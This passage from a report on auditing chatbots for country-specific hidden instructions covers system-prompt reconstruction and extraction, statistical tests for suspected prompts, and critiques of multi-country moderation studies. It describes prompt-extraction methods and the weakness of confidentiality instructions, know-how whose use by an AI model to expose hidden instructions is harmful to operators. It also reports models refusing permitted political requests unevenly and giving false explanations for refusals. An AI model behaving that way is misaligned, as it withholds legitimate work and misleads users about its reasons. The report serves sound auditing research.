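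Reconstructed prompts tend to preserve the original's meaning but not its exact wording. Reconstructions of user requests to Llama 2 Chat had an average similarity of 0.97 to the originals, but only 21 per cent were exact. For 29 real system prompts from OpenAI's store of customized chatbots, the average similarity was 0.90, but token overlap scored only 0.38 out of 1. Reconstructions also tended towards 200 tokens regardless of the original's length. When the original prompts averaged 433 tokens, the reconstructions averaged 204, and the similarity was still 0.97.

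Different prompts can also produce much the same answers. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) built a system that takes one answer and proposes several prompts, all of which lead the model to respond similarly. A tester may therefore be unable to tell from ordinary answers which of these prompts the operator wrote.

Rules that apply only in certain conversations are the hardest to reconstruct. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov describe a prompt that makes a chatbot act as a historian until the user enters a particular word, and then as a technologist. A tester who does not know the word would reconstruct only the historian role. A rule about one country's election will not affect answers about cooking. Reconstruction can give a good idea of a chatbot's role and tone, but is a poor way to find a narrow regional rule unless the tester already knows the rule's subject.

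### Testing whether a suspected prompt is in use

A tester who has a candidate prompt from a leak, a recovery or a published document can use prompt membership inference to test whether a service's answers are consistent with it. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) explains one such test, Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues introduced in 2025. The tester runs a copy of the service's model with the candidate prompt and asks both the copy and the service the same questions, several times each. The tester then converts the answers to embeddings, averages the embeddings from each source and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages.

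A permutation test then gives the p-value, as in Model Equality Testing, with the answers to each question shuffled separately. A small p-value suggests that the prompts differ.

Kröger and Barkett used the test to look for political steering. They altered the prompts of three models to make each adopt a conspiracy theory without mentioning it. Using general questions about politics, the test detected 185 of 186 alterations and raised two false alarms in 114 comparisons of identical prompts. They also added a conservative Christian slant to xAI's much longer published prompt for Grok 4. The test detected this in all 37 trials and raised no false alarms in 13 trials without the change, though they tried only one altered version. A rule about a single border dispute would affect far fewer answers than a new worldview does.

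Changes that do not matter can also trigger the test. Kröger and Barkett note that typing errors in a prompt can be enough. A tester should therefore report the size of the difference as well as the p-value, which the framework in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) allows.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, reversed the null hypothesis. Their method assumes that the service has an unrelated prompt and looks for evidence that it is using the candidate or a paraphrase of it. For each question, they calculate

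gap = similarity(candidate, service) − similarity(candidate, unrelated prompt)

The subtraction accounts for how similar answers to the same question are under almost any prompt. In a study of 288,000 answers, the choice of prompt explained 24.4 per cent of the variation on average. It explained 42.9 per cent on mathematics problems but only 1.7 per cent on a general-knowledge test, where most questions have one right answer. A copied prompt produced a larger gap than an unrelated prompt 87.6 per cent of the time when the model was the same, and 72.5 per cent of the time when it was different.

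Chen and colleagues propose to call a prompt a copy if more than half of 25 questions give a positive gap. This threshold looks too low. If an unrelated prompt is as likely to give a positive gap as a negative one, the rule will wrongly label it a copy half the time. Requiring at least 18 positive gaps would cut the false-alarm rate to about 2 per cent. Copies gave a positive gap on 78.6 per cent of questions, so the test would detect about 85 per cent of them if the questions were independent.

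Neither test is well suited to finding one added sentence. Chen and colleagues' method is meant to recognize a prompt even after heavy rewriting, so it would probably treat the global prompt and a regional version with one extra rule as the same. Prompt Detective might reject the global prompt because of a different date. A better test would run two reference prompts on the same model, one with the suspected rule and one without, and check which one's answers are closer to those from Dubai. Most of the questions should be about the subject of the rule. The test should also account for style, because adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone reduced Chen and colleagues' score on a short-answer task from 0.978 to 0.547, where 0.5 is guessing.

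### Counting hidden tokens

Some APIs reveal how long a hidden prompt is, because they report the number of input tokens in each request. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared this number with its own count for the same message in the model's official format. The counts differed on 44 per cent of the 75 endpoints tested through OpenRouter, but most of these differences were not clear signs of hidden instructions. Only nine endpoints reported the same number of extra tokens each time. Five of those reported a single extra token, which could be a formatting mark, and the largest surplus was 25 tokens, enough for a sentence or two.

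Where a provider has regional endpoints, comparing their token counts for the same message is probably the easiest check. If the message uses 30 more tokens in one region every time, the provider is adding something there or formatting the message differently. Equal counts are weaker evidence that the hidden prompts match, since one rule can replace another of the same length. Consumer apps normally do not show token counts.

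Wang and colleagues also found that a system prompt can cause false positives in tests for model substitution. They gave five small models a system message containing only a space, and Model Equality Testing reported a difference for three of them even though the weights had not changed. A regional auditor who gets a positive result from that test should check token counts before suspecting a different model.

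### Comparing recovered prompts from two countries

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a chatbot has a hidden rule for users in the UAE. The tester opens six new accounts in Dubai and six in Boston, uses English and the same version of the app throughout, and recovers the prompt once from each account within an hour. The table shows invented results.

| Content of the recovered text | Dubai | Boston | Likely explanation |
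|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the model and its developer | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Shared prompt |
| User's city | 6 of 6 ("Dubai") | 6 of 6 ("Boston") | Slot filled in for each user |
| Rule about citing web pages | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | Incomplete recovery |
| Rule to use only official sources on a border dispute | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 | Possible regional rule |

Comparing whole texts would probably not reveal the rule. The average similarity might be 0.93 between texts from the same city and 0.92 between texts from different cities. In the simplified calculation above, one extra sentence would cause a gap of about 0.01, which would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between recoveries.

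Counting individual sentences works better. If the rule about the border dispute were equally likely to appear in either city, the probability of all five appearances being in the same city would be 12 in 792, or about 1.5 per cent. But the tester noticed this sentence because it stood out, so the figure needs correcting for the number of sentences in the texts. If there are 40 different sentences, even a split of six to none would be unconvincing, because its probability of 2 in 924 for any one sentence becomes about 9 per cent when multiplied by 40. The tester should therefore repeat the recovery with 12 new accounts and test only the sentence about the border dispute. If it again appears five times in Dubai and never in Boston, the 1.5 per cent needs no correction.

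Using many accounts also reduces the risk of mistaking an experiment on some users for a regional difference. Suppose the company is testing a new prompt on a random half of its users worldwide. With one account in each city, the two accounts would be in different groups half the time, and repeating the recovery on them would only reproduce the false regional difference. With six accounts in each city, the probability that all the Dubai accounts are in one group and all the Boston accounts are in the other is 1 in 2,048.

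The most troublesome possibility is that the model makes up the rule because its prompt includes the user's city. When asked about its instructions, a model whose prompt gives the location as Dubai may make up the same rules about Emirati politics nearly every time. The recovered prompts would then agree within each city and differ between cities, even though the template was the same. To check for this, the tester can run the model through its API with the recovered Boston prompt, change only the city to Dubai, and repeat the recovery. If the rule appears there too, the location is enough to produce it. If it does not, the tester can ask ordinary questions about the border dispute in both cities and see whether the answers follow the supposed rule.

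### Evidence of country-specific instructions

These studies provide no well-documented example of a hidden instruction specifically for users in one country. They compared models, prompts and defences rather than countries, so they do not show how common such instructions are.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorized change. This comes close to a regional system prompt, but the instruction was about a country rather than for the people who live there. As Kröger and Barkett point out, the modified prompt never became public, so outsiders cannot check its wording. A screenshot of a supposed regional prompt from a single account would be even weaker evidence, because it could be fabricated, come from an experiment on some users, or show a standard prompt with the user's location filled in.

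### The case for keeping prompts confidential

Li and colleagues describe system prompts as important intellectual property that sets out how a service works, and a competitor who obtains one can imitate the product for almost nothing. Zheng and colleagues raise a security concern, warning that a prompt can reveal when a model refuses requests and which exceptions it makes, which would help someone planning to misuse the model.

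The usual argument against keeping system prompts secret is that secrecy does not work well enough to justify the loss of transparency. Zhang and colleagues, who built output2prompt, argue that nobody should treat prompts as secrets or put confidential information in them. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on four leading models, telling a model not to reveal its prompt reduced the similarity of the recovered text by 6 per cent on average. Detailed instructions about known extraction methods reduced it by 18.4 per cent. Some developers, including xAI, publish their prompts voluntarily.

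Imperfect secrecy may still be worth something to a company, since a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.7 is less useful to a competitor than the original. A stronger argument for regional auditors is that they need very little of the text. A company could disclose only the sentences that vary by country and keep its tool instructions and safety rules private. The product's value is unlikely to depend on those regional sentences. Disclosing them could show users which subjects a government has restricted, but OpenAI has already promised to tell ChatGPT users what type of information it omits when the law requires an omission.

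## Comparing answers from different countries

A tester who cannot recover a hidden instruction can still look for its effects by asking the same questions from several countries. But users in different countries usually also write in different languages, ask about different governments and have different locations filled in by the software. Any of these differences can change a chatbot's answers even if the company treats every country alike.

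### The NDSS 2026 study

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues made an unusually large comparison of this kind in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. They collected 1,118 statements and questions that they expected chatbots to handle cautiously, covering politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and miscellaneous dangerous or offensive requests, such as how to build a bomb. Most of the political ones concerned one of 12 countries. The researchers machine-translated the statements and questions into 13 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately, and had native speakers check the translations.

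The researchers tested 15 models. Eight were available through their developers' APIs: three GPT models, two Gemini models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 2 and DeepSeek V3. The researchers queried these through VPNs so that the requests appeared to come from each of the 12 countries. They ran the other seven, all open-weights models, only on their own servers, where they also ran a copy of DeepSeek. In total they collected over 700,000 answers at a cost of about €5,100. They did not test the consumer apps.

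The study divides moderation into two kinds. Hard moderation is an outright refusal, an error or an empty answer. Soft moderation is an answer that evades the question, buries the information under disclaimers, leaves out sensitive details, misstates the facts or changes the subject. Three language models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. Two of them also voted on soft moderation, along with a classifier the researchers had trained to detect it using about 31,000 examples.

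The trained classifier flagged 54 per cent of answers as soft moderation, while the two language models flagged only 16 and 17 per cent. Two people checked more than 12,000 classifications by hand and judged the classifier accurate in 91 per cent of cases. But it applied the label broadly. When Gemini strongly disagreed with the statement that gay people are a burden to society, the classifier counted the reply as soft moderation, and the researchers agreed, because the model had declined to engage with the user's hateful opinion. Many readers would call that reply a straight answer. A higher moderation rate in one country may therefore mean that the chatbot disagrees with users more often there, not that it withholds more information.

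Moderation rates differed greatly by subject, from 70 per cent for the miscellaneous statements to 17 per cent for politics and 13 per cent for religion. Overall rates by model ranged from 20.6 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 38.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The median moderated answer was less than half as long as the median unmoderated one and arrived in 3.3 seconds, compared with 6.0. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that the speed may come from filters that act early, but shorter answers also take less time to generate.

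### Russia's high average

Russia had the highest moderation rate, 33.0 per cent, compared with a global average of 29.8 per cent. In pairwise tests, its rate was significantly higher than every other country's except Cuba's and Iran's. The researchers could not reach the same models everywhere, so the apparent regional difference may partly reflect which models they tested in each country.

| Vantage point | Models available through an API |
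|---|---|
| United States, Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | All eight |
| China | DeepSeek and both Gemini models |
| Russia | DeepSeek, Claude and Grok |
| Cuba, Iran | DeepSeek |

Russia's average therefore includes Claude, the most heavily moderated model, and leaves out GPT-4.1, the least. Suppose that no model treats Russian requests differently. Claude's rate is then 38.4 per cent. DeepSeek's API had rates of 26.8 per cent for soft moderation and 3.5 per cent for hard, or about 30.3 per cent together. If Grok's rate was also 30.3 per cent, the average for Russia would be

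(38.4 + 30.3 + 30.3) ÷ 3 = 33.0

which is exactly what the researchers found. The choice of Grok's rate is only an illustration, but it must lie between the lowest rate of any model, 20.6 per cent, and the highest, 38.4 per cent. The average for Russia would then be between 29.8 and 35.7 per cent. Even at the bottom of that range, Russia would match the global average without any regional policy.

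The significance tests do not solve this problem. Lipphardt and colleagues describe them as pairwise binomial regressions between countries, corrected for the number of comparisons but not adjusted for which models were available. A small p-value shows that answers collected through Russia had a higher moderation rate overall, but not that any one model's rate was higher there.

The breakdown by subject also gives little reason to suspect a Russian policy. Political statements sent from Russia had a moderation rate 15 per cent below average, whereas one would expect a higher rate if companies were trying to satisfy the Russian government. China's rate for hate speech, 54.5 per cent above average, has the same weakness as Russia's overall figure, because only three models were available in China.

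A fairer test would use only DeepSeek, Claude and Grok, and compare Russia with the eight countries where all three were also available. The researchers have published the models' answers, so anyone could do this without querying the models again.

### Gemini on German politics

Comparing a model with itself avoids this problem. The most striking example in the study is Gemini 2.5 Flash's moderation rate for statements about German politics, which was over 50 per cent for requests from India, about 35 per cent from Germany and about 29 per cent from Brazil. The difference between India and Brazil was statistically significant (p < 0.0001).

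However, the researchers did not ask exactly the same questions everywhere. To save money, they chose ten statements by hand from each group, such as German politics, and used those for every model and country. They then drew up to ten more at random from the rest of the group. They do not say whether they made a new draw for each country, but they call this part of the set "variable" and designed the draw to use every statement equally often, which is possible only if different runs used different statements.

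There are 56 statements about German politics, so the random ten came from a pool of 46. If India and Brazil had separate draws, they would have shared about two of those ten on average. Of the 20 statements sent from each country, about 12 would have been the same and eight different.

If Gemini behaved identically in both countries, the ten fixed statements would have had about the same moderation rate, so a difference of 21 percentage points over all 20 statements would require a difference of 42 points in the random ten. This could happen if India's draw contained about four more provocative statements than Brazil's. In an extreme case, where Gemini always moderates 18 of the 46 statements and never moderates the others, two separate draws would differ by at least four such statements about 7 per cent of the time. Gemini was available in nine countries, which makes 36 pairs, so chance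 alone would produce two or three differences of this size. The researchers also highlighted this example from several hundred combinations of model and statement group.

The p-value is probably too small as well. With 20 statements in 13 languages, there were about 260 answers per country, and if these were independent, the difference between India and Brazil would be about five standard errors. But a model that avoids a question in Spanish will often avoid it in Portuguese too. If language made no difference, there would be only 20 independent observations per country, and the difference would be about 1.4 standard errors. The true figure is presumably between these two.

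The researchers also asked each question only once per language in each country, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Random variation between answers is unlikely to explain a difference of 21 points across 260 answers, but without repeated answers, we can't tell whether any particular statement consistently got a different response in India. Collection took about three months, so an unannounced update could have affected some countries' answers and not others.

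Gemini may still have treated India and Brazil differently. A good next step would be to compare only the ten fixed statements, which the published data should allow. If the difference remained, the tester could submit those statements several times from both countries on the same day.

### Which results survive

The differences between models are too large for sampling to explain. In the German set, for example, the moderation rate for statements about sexuality was 54.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6.9 per cent for GPT-4.1. The differences between subjects are similarly clear.

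The language results are also fairly strong, because the researchers put each selected statement to the models in every language. Overall moderation rates ranged from 22.4 per cent in Portuguese to 33.8 per cent in Zulu. German had the most outright refusals. Part of the difference may come from the translations or from classifiers that work less well in some languages, but 70 of the 78 language pairs differed significantly in soft moderation.

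Some of the evidence presented as geographic is about language. The paper's summary reports relative differences of up to 60 per cent "across locations", but its example compares languages, with soft moderation in 14.3 per cent of German contexts and 24.9 per cent of Zulu ones. In their conference talk, Lipphardt and colleagues themselves said that the user's location had a small effect and the language had a large one, while the content of the question and the choice of model had the largest effects.

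The study therefore does not rule out a small effect of location, but it does not establish one for any particular model. Because the researchers relied on VPNs and APIs, they could also have missed rules that depend on the account's country or apply only in an app.

The only regional difference beyond doubt is that some companies refuse to serve some countries at all. The companies disclosed this difference in a message their APIs returned.

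### The language of the question

Even when every user gets the same model, its answers can differ by language in a way that looks like a national policy. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues asked commercial models about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each had come from, and rated the one from Chinese as more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. If language made no difference, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

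ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports, for example, that when the researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it said that China is not generally considered one. When they asked in Chinese, it said that the answer depends on how one defines democracy.

Waight and colleagues attribute much of this to training data. They searched CulturaX, a large public collection of text for training language models, and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 per cent, matched material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. That is about 41 times the number that matched Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was 24 per cent. Commercial models also completed distinctive phrases from state media 3 to 10 per cent of the time, which suggests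 that their training data included such material.

The researchers trained Llama 2 further on this material to test whether it could change the model's answers. After as few as 6,400 documents, the altered model gave a more favourable answer than the original nearly 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese. The effect also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those with similar writing systems. This experiment is the best evidence that state media can cause the difference, but it used an older open model and cannot show how much of the difference in ChatGPT or Claude state media explains.

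The pattern extends beyond China. Among 37 countries with one dominant language, those with less media freedom got more favourable answers about their governments in the local language than in English, while countries with a free press showed little difference. This part of the study is a correlation, and other factors that vary with press freedom could explain it. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, according to ABC News.

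A tester who asked about the Communist Party in Chinese from Shanghai and in English from Boston would therefore expect a more favourable answer in Shanghai, even if the same server handled both requests. Asking in both languages from both cities would separate the effect of language from the effect of location.

The language of a prompt can also change which country a model assumes the user is in. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression", without naming a country. They ran each prompt in English and Chinese under three system-prompt settings and classified all 2,520 answers by hand. When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5 per cent of answers to English prompts described American rules, and 53.3 per cent of answers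 to Chinese prompts described China's.

The same tendency appeared in all seven models. Wang and Suresh point out that companies may add hidden localization to API requests, so their experiment does not isolate the effect of language. But they ran three of the models on their own machines, where no company could have added anything, and those three shifted in the same direction, so hidden localization is not needed to explain the pattern. Someone in Toronto who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese could get an answer about China, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the company had a special version for some Canadian users.

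### When a company uses language to target a country

A company can aim a restriction at one country by applying it to that country's language, so a difference between languages may be deliberate. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, found patterns that could reflect this. They used 156,486 answers from 14 models to the request "Tell me about", followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. They made the requests in the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), where the model supported them.

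Only 3.3 per cent of the answers were refusals, but they were unevenly distributed. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian, and also refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Noels and colleagues suggest that the models' makers may have adapted them to a domestic audience. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, but refused most often in Arabic. Claude and GPT-4o refused most often in Chinese.

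The Arabic result suggests that not every difference between languages reflects a policy. Two Chinese companies have no obvious reason to restrict Arabic more than Chinese, and the French model Mistral also refused most often in Arabic. Some refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the person, which may have been true. Noels and colleagues usually could not tell whether a refusal was intentional.

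They also counted an omission as soft censorship if at least 80 per cent of the models that gave a valid description included the missing detail, such as an accusation of war crimes against a politician. Baidu's chatbot Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but left out such details relatively often, which a test that counted only refusals would have missed. The measure has weaknesses. Most of the models came from Western companies, so the consensus may reflect a Western view of what matters, and some of the models with the most omissions also wrote shorter answers.

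Under this report's definition, a restriction that depends only on language is not a regional variant, because a Russian speaker in Berlin would encounter it too. It could still affect mostly people in one country. An audit entirely in English would miss it, while an audit in each country's language would find it but could not distinguish it from a rule based on location. Noels and colleagues compared languages but not locations, so their results cannot show which of the two a company uses.

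### The country the question is about

Models also respond differently depending on which government a user wants to criticize. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, measured this in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 it tested ten models from six developers, mostly through servers in the United States. It always used English and an IP address in Australia, so the user's language and location stayed the same.

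The Board chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it picked four targets, such as the head of state and the government as a whole. It sent each model seven requests about each target, repeating each request five times, and obtained 13,524 usable answers out of a possible 14,000.

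Two of the requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). The models refused 34 per cent of these requests for the restrictive places and 14 per cent for the permissive ones. The Board's analysis, unlike the regressions in the NDSS study, allowed for differences between models, as well as between jurisdictions and targets. The estimated odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 27). The interval is wide partly because the analysis compared only ten places.

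The models behind this average differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 per cent of the requests about permissive places and 59 per cent of those about restrictive ones, and Gemini 3 Pro refused 1 and 30 per cent respectively. GPT-5.2's rates were almost equal, at 23 and 24 per cent, and Grok 4 Fast never refused.

The Board tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 from a single address in Australia. The model wrote all five flyers against King Charles III and refused all five against King Vajiralongkorn of Thailand. If a tester in London and another in Bangkok each asked for a flyer against their own king, they would probably see the same contrast and might report that Anthropic censors its model in Thailand. To check whether the answers depend on the user's location, the testers would need to ask about both kings from both cities.

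The models' own explanations would make the mistake easier. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although that law does not apply to a user in Australia. Claude's stated reason for refusing to criticize the crown prince of Saudi Arabia was that it could not criticize any specific political leader, but it had written flyers against Donald Trump. The Board warns that such explanations are unreliable evidence of why a model refused.

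Local law also does not fully explain the pattern. Taiwan strongly protects free speech but had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other four permissive places. The model may associate Taiwan with disputes involving China. The Board could not determine the causes, but suggests that training data, later safety training and companies' policies may all contribute.

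The results also depend on the type of request. For both groups of places, the models refused 41 per cent of the Board's requests for a yes-or-no opinion about a leader or government, and more than 90 per cent of requests involving violence. A tester who used only opinion questions might find no difference in refusals, even though the opinions themselves differed. The models more often answered that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive governments, and often mentioned the risk to the user.

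The Board did not test whether a user's location makes a difference. It says models might refuse even more often if a request appeared to put someone at legal risk. If so, location and subject would have a combined effect that neither the Board's study nor a study limited to neutral subjects could detect.

### A location in the prompt

In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) tested whether adding a line with the user's location to the prompt, as many apps do, affects answers that have nothing to do with location. They gave five models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and varied the user's stated location across 193 countries. They put the location in a profile block before the request, in the system prompt, or in both.

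An answer counted as a leak if it mentioned the country or used a word derived from its name. When no location was given, at most 0.04 per cent of answers were leaks. The table shows the leakage rates when a location was given.

| Model | System prompt | Profile block | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 14.1% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.2% | 9.3% | 10.3% |
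| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 17.2% | 24.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

When Qwen's profile block put the user in Kiribati, for example, Qwen's metaphor for time was a tide in Kiribati. These rates probably underestimate the total effect, since Col and Chan looked for names and would have missed regional slang or changed cultural assumptions.

Even the lowest rate, 3.8 per cent, could affect a statistical test. About ten of 250 answers would mention the user's country, so a tester comparing answers from Dubai and Boston would find place names in one set that rarely appeared in the other. Replacing all place names with the same neutral word before the comparison would remove the most obvious effect, but not changes in the rest of the answer.

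Col and Chan also tried a control in which the location was "Unknown". Llama still produced leaks in 0.5 to 2.9 per cent of answers, up to 72 times its rate with no profile, and sometimes treated "Unknown" as the name of a place. Testers should therefore compare prompts that differ only in the place named, rather than comparing a prompt that gives a location with one that has no location line.

This experiment shows that a location can change the content of harmless answers, but it did not measure refusals or political slant. The NDSS researchers ran a small test of moderation, adding locations to prompts for a local copy of Qwen 2.5, and found no significant change in its moderation rate. One model is too few to settle the question, especially since Col and Chan found large differences between models. A location line is a good explanation for local details in the answers, but a tester who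 finds a difference in refusals has to check whether a location line could have caused it on that service.

### A design that separates the causes

Suppose a tester suspects that a chatbot avoids questions about politics in the UAE when the user is in the UAE. The simplest comparison is between an Emirati who writes in Arabic from Dubai and an American who writes in English from Boston, but these users differ in at least four ways. The tester can vary each one separately:

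- the network connection, in Dubai or Boston
- the country where the user registered and pays for the account, the UAE or the United States
- the language, Arabic or English
- the location stated in the message, "I live in Dubai" or "I live in Boston"

These four factors have 16 combinations. For each one, the tester asks the same 20 questions about Emirati politics five times, which gives 100 answers per combination and 1,600 in all. The table shows invented results for six combinations.

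| Network | Account | Language | Stated location | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | US | English | Boston | 10 |
| Dubai | US | English | Boston | 11 |
| Boston | UAE | English | Boston | 24 |
| Boston | US | Arabic | Boston | 19 |
| Boston | US | English | Dubai | 12 |
| Dubai | UAE | Arabic | Dubai | 35 |

The simple comparison, between the first and last rows, gives a difference of 25 percentage points. Changing only the account adds 14 points, the language nine, the stated location two and the network one, so a tester who used only a VPN would have found almost no difference. In this example, the company seems to apply a rule based on the account's country, but more than a third of the difference comes from language and would have appeared without any such rule.

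The other ten combinations matter because a company might apply a rule only when two signals agree, such as a UAE account and a connection from Dubai. Changing one factor at a time from the Boston baseline would never trigger that rule. The full set also makes better use of the data, since the tester can compare all 800 answers collected with a UAE account with all 800 collected with an American one. A suitable regression is

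log odds of refusal = question + a × network + b × account + c × language + d × stated location + e × (network × account)

Each of the four factors is 1 for the UAE version and 0 for the American one. The "question" term lets the refusal rate vary between questions, and e measures any extra effect when both the network and the account are Emirati. The tester can add terms for other combinations in the same way, and should either analyse each model separately or include a term for the model.

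The 1,600 answers are not independent because they come from only 20 questions. Wang and Suresh faced a similar problem and calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts and models instead of individual answers. A regional tester can resample questions in the same way. For the same number of requests, adding new questions is therefore usually more useful than repeating old ones many more times.

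The tester should also run the same 16 combinations with equally sensitive questions about another country, such as Thailand, and with harmless questions. If a UAE account leads to more refusals on all three sets of questions, the cause may be an older model or a stricter general filter. An increase only on Emirati politics would be much stronger evidence of a targeted rule. The harmless questions would also provide the safe baseline that Lipphardt and colleagues say their study lacked.

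To control for translation, two translators can prepare separate Arabic versions of each question, so the tester can see how much the answers vary with wording alone. Native speakers should score the answers without knowing which account or network was used, and should record answers that disagree with the user separately from answers that evade the question.

If the network connection seems to affect refusals, one more check is needed. The app may add a city based on the IP address to the system prompt, and the location in the user's message might not override it. As with recovered prompts, the tester can use the API to change only the city in the system prompt. If refusals rise by about as much as they did over the Dubai connection, an ordinary location line could explain the difference.

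Finally, the tester can add an Arabic-speaking country outside the Gulf. If a user in Cairo with an Egyptian account gets the same refusals in Arabic as the user in Dubai, the cause is unlikely to be a rule for the UAE alone.

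## Comparing consumer apps, developer APIs and cloud partners

Consumer apps are difficult to automate, so many researchers running large regional comparisons test the API and assume that the app behaves in much the same way. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) warns that this assumption may be wrong, because chatbot users never encounter the API. Studies that keep the country fixed give some idea of how much the access route alone changes the answers.

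### The Dual Standards study

*Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as the NDSS study, compared websites with APIs directly. The group wrote 100 statements and questions in English, 20 each on religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other offensive or dangerous subjects. In one week of October 2025, a researcher in California put each of them to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, once through the API and once through the website. Scripts collected the API answers, but the websites blocked automation, so the researcher entered the website prompts by hand.

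Two authors then jointly decided which answer in each pair was more moderated. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same pairs separately. The paper concludes that the websites were consistently stricter. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs each judge rated as different, with the p-value from an exact sign test.

| Judge | Service | Website stricter | API stricter | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
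| Human annotators | Gemini | 6 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Human annotators | ChatGPT | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 18 | 9 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT | 18 | 13 | 0.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini | 42 | 6 | below 0.000001 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | ChatGPT | 78 | 5 | below 0.000001 |

The sign test ignores the pairs that a judge rated equal. If the website and the API were equally strict, each remaining pair would be like a coin toss. The human annotators saw ten differences for Gemini, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as six to four is

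p = 2 × (210 + 120 + 45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 ≈ 0.75

where the numbers in brackets are the ways to get six, seven, eight, nine or ten heads in ten tosses. The human judgements are therefore what one would expect if there were no difference at all. They do not rule one out either. With ten differing pairs, only a split of nine to one or ten to nil would have been significant at the 5 per cent level, and with ChatGPT's four pairs, no split could have been.

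GPT-4o's results lean towards the paper's conclusion but are also too weak to establish it. Only Claude's results are strongly one-sided, and there are reasons to doubt them. Claude agreed with the human annotators on just 14 per cent of the ChatGPT pairs. Its instructions were to count extra warnings and disclaimers as moderation, and ChatGPT's website answers had more room for both because they were about twice as long as its API answers. The instructions also attached a label to each answer. If the labels named the interface, as the result categories suggest, an expectation that public websites give more cautious answers may have influenced Claude.

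Lipphardt and colleagues also ran DeBERTa, the classifier from their NDSS study, which rates each answer on its own. For ChatGPT, it flagged more website answers than API answers (86 per cent against 26 per cent), but for Gemini it flagged fewer (78 per cent against 89 per cent). Combining the two services gives 82 per cent for website answers and 58 per cent for API answers, which seems to support the paper's conclusion but obscures Gemini's opposite result. For Gemini, the classifier flagged only the API answer for 15 statements and only the website answer for four. A sign test on those 19 gives p of about 0.02, which is moderate evidence that Gemini's API was stricter than its website.

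The paper suggests that companies filter their websites more heavily on subjects that attract public scrutiny. As evidence, it reports that on sexuality, GPT-4o found Gemini's website stricter than the API seven times as often as the reverse. That category has only 20 statements, so the ratio probably means seven statements against one (p is about 0.07). On the miscellaneous offensive subjects, GPT-4o found the API stricter more often.

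The study had no harmless statements as a control, which Lipphardt and colleagues acknowledge. Without them, a reader can't tell whether ChatGPT's website gives more cautious answers about sensitive subjects or longer and more heavily qualified answers about everything. The study also has no repeated answers from the same interface, so nobody knows how often Claude would have rated two API answers to the same question as different. A better version would collect two answers from each interface and show the judges every pairing in random order without labels.

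The prompts also differed slightly. Every statement came with the same introductory sentence, but the researchers sent that sentence to the API as a system prompt and typed it into the website as part of the user's message. Models can respond differently to the two.

Answer length is the study's best evidence that the interfaces differ. ChatGPT's answers averaged 2,752 characters on the website and 1,389 through the API, while Gemini's API answers were about a third longer than its website answers. Both differences are far too large to be due to chance.

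### A larger comparison of apps and APIs

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, controlled the comparison much more carefully, though they mainly studied accuracy rather than moderation. Between March and May 2026, they put questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times through the website and five through the API. Their software waited until every session was ready, then sent the question to all of them within seconds, so an update was unlikely to affect only the website or only the API. They switched off memory, personalization and web search where they could. They couldn't turn off Gemini's search, so they asked the model not to use it.

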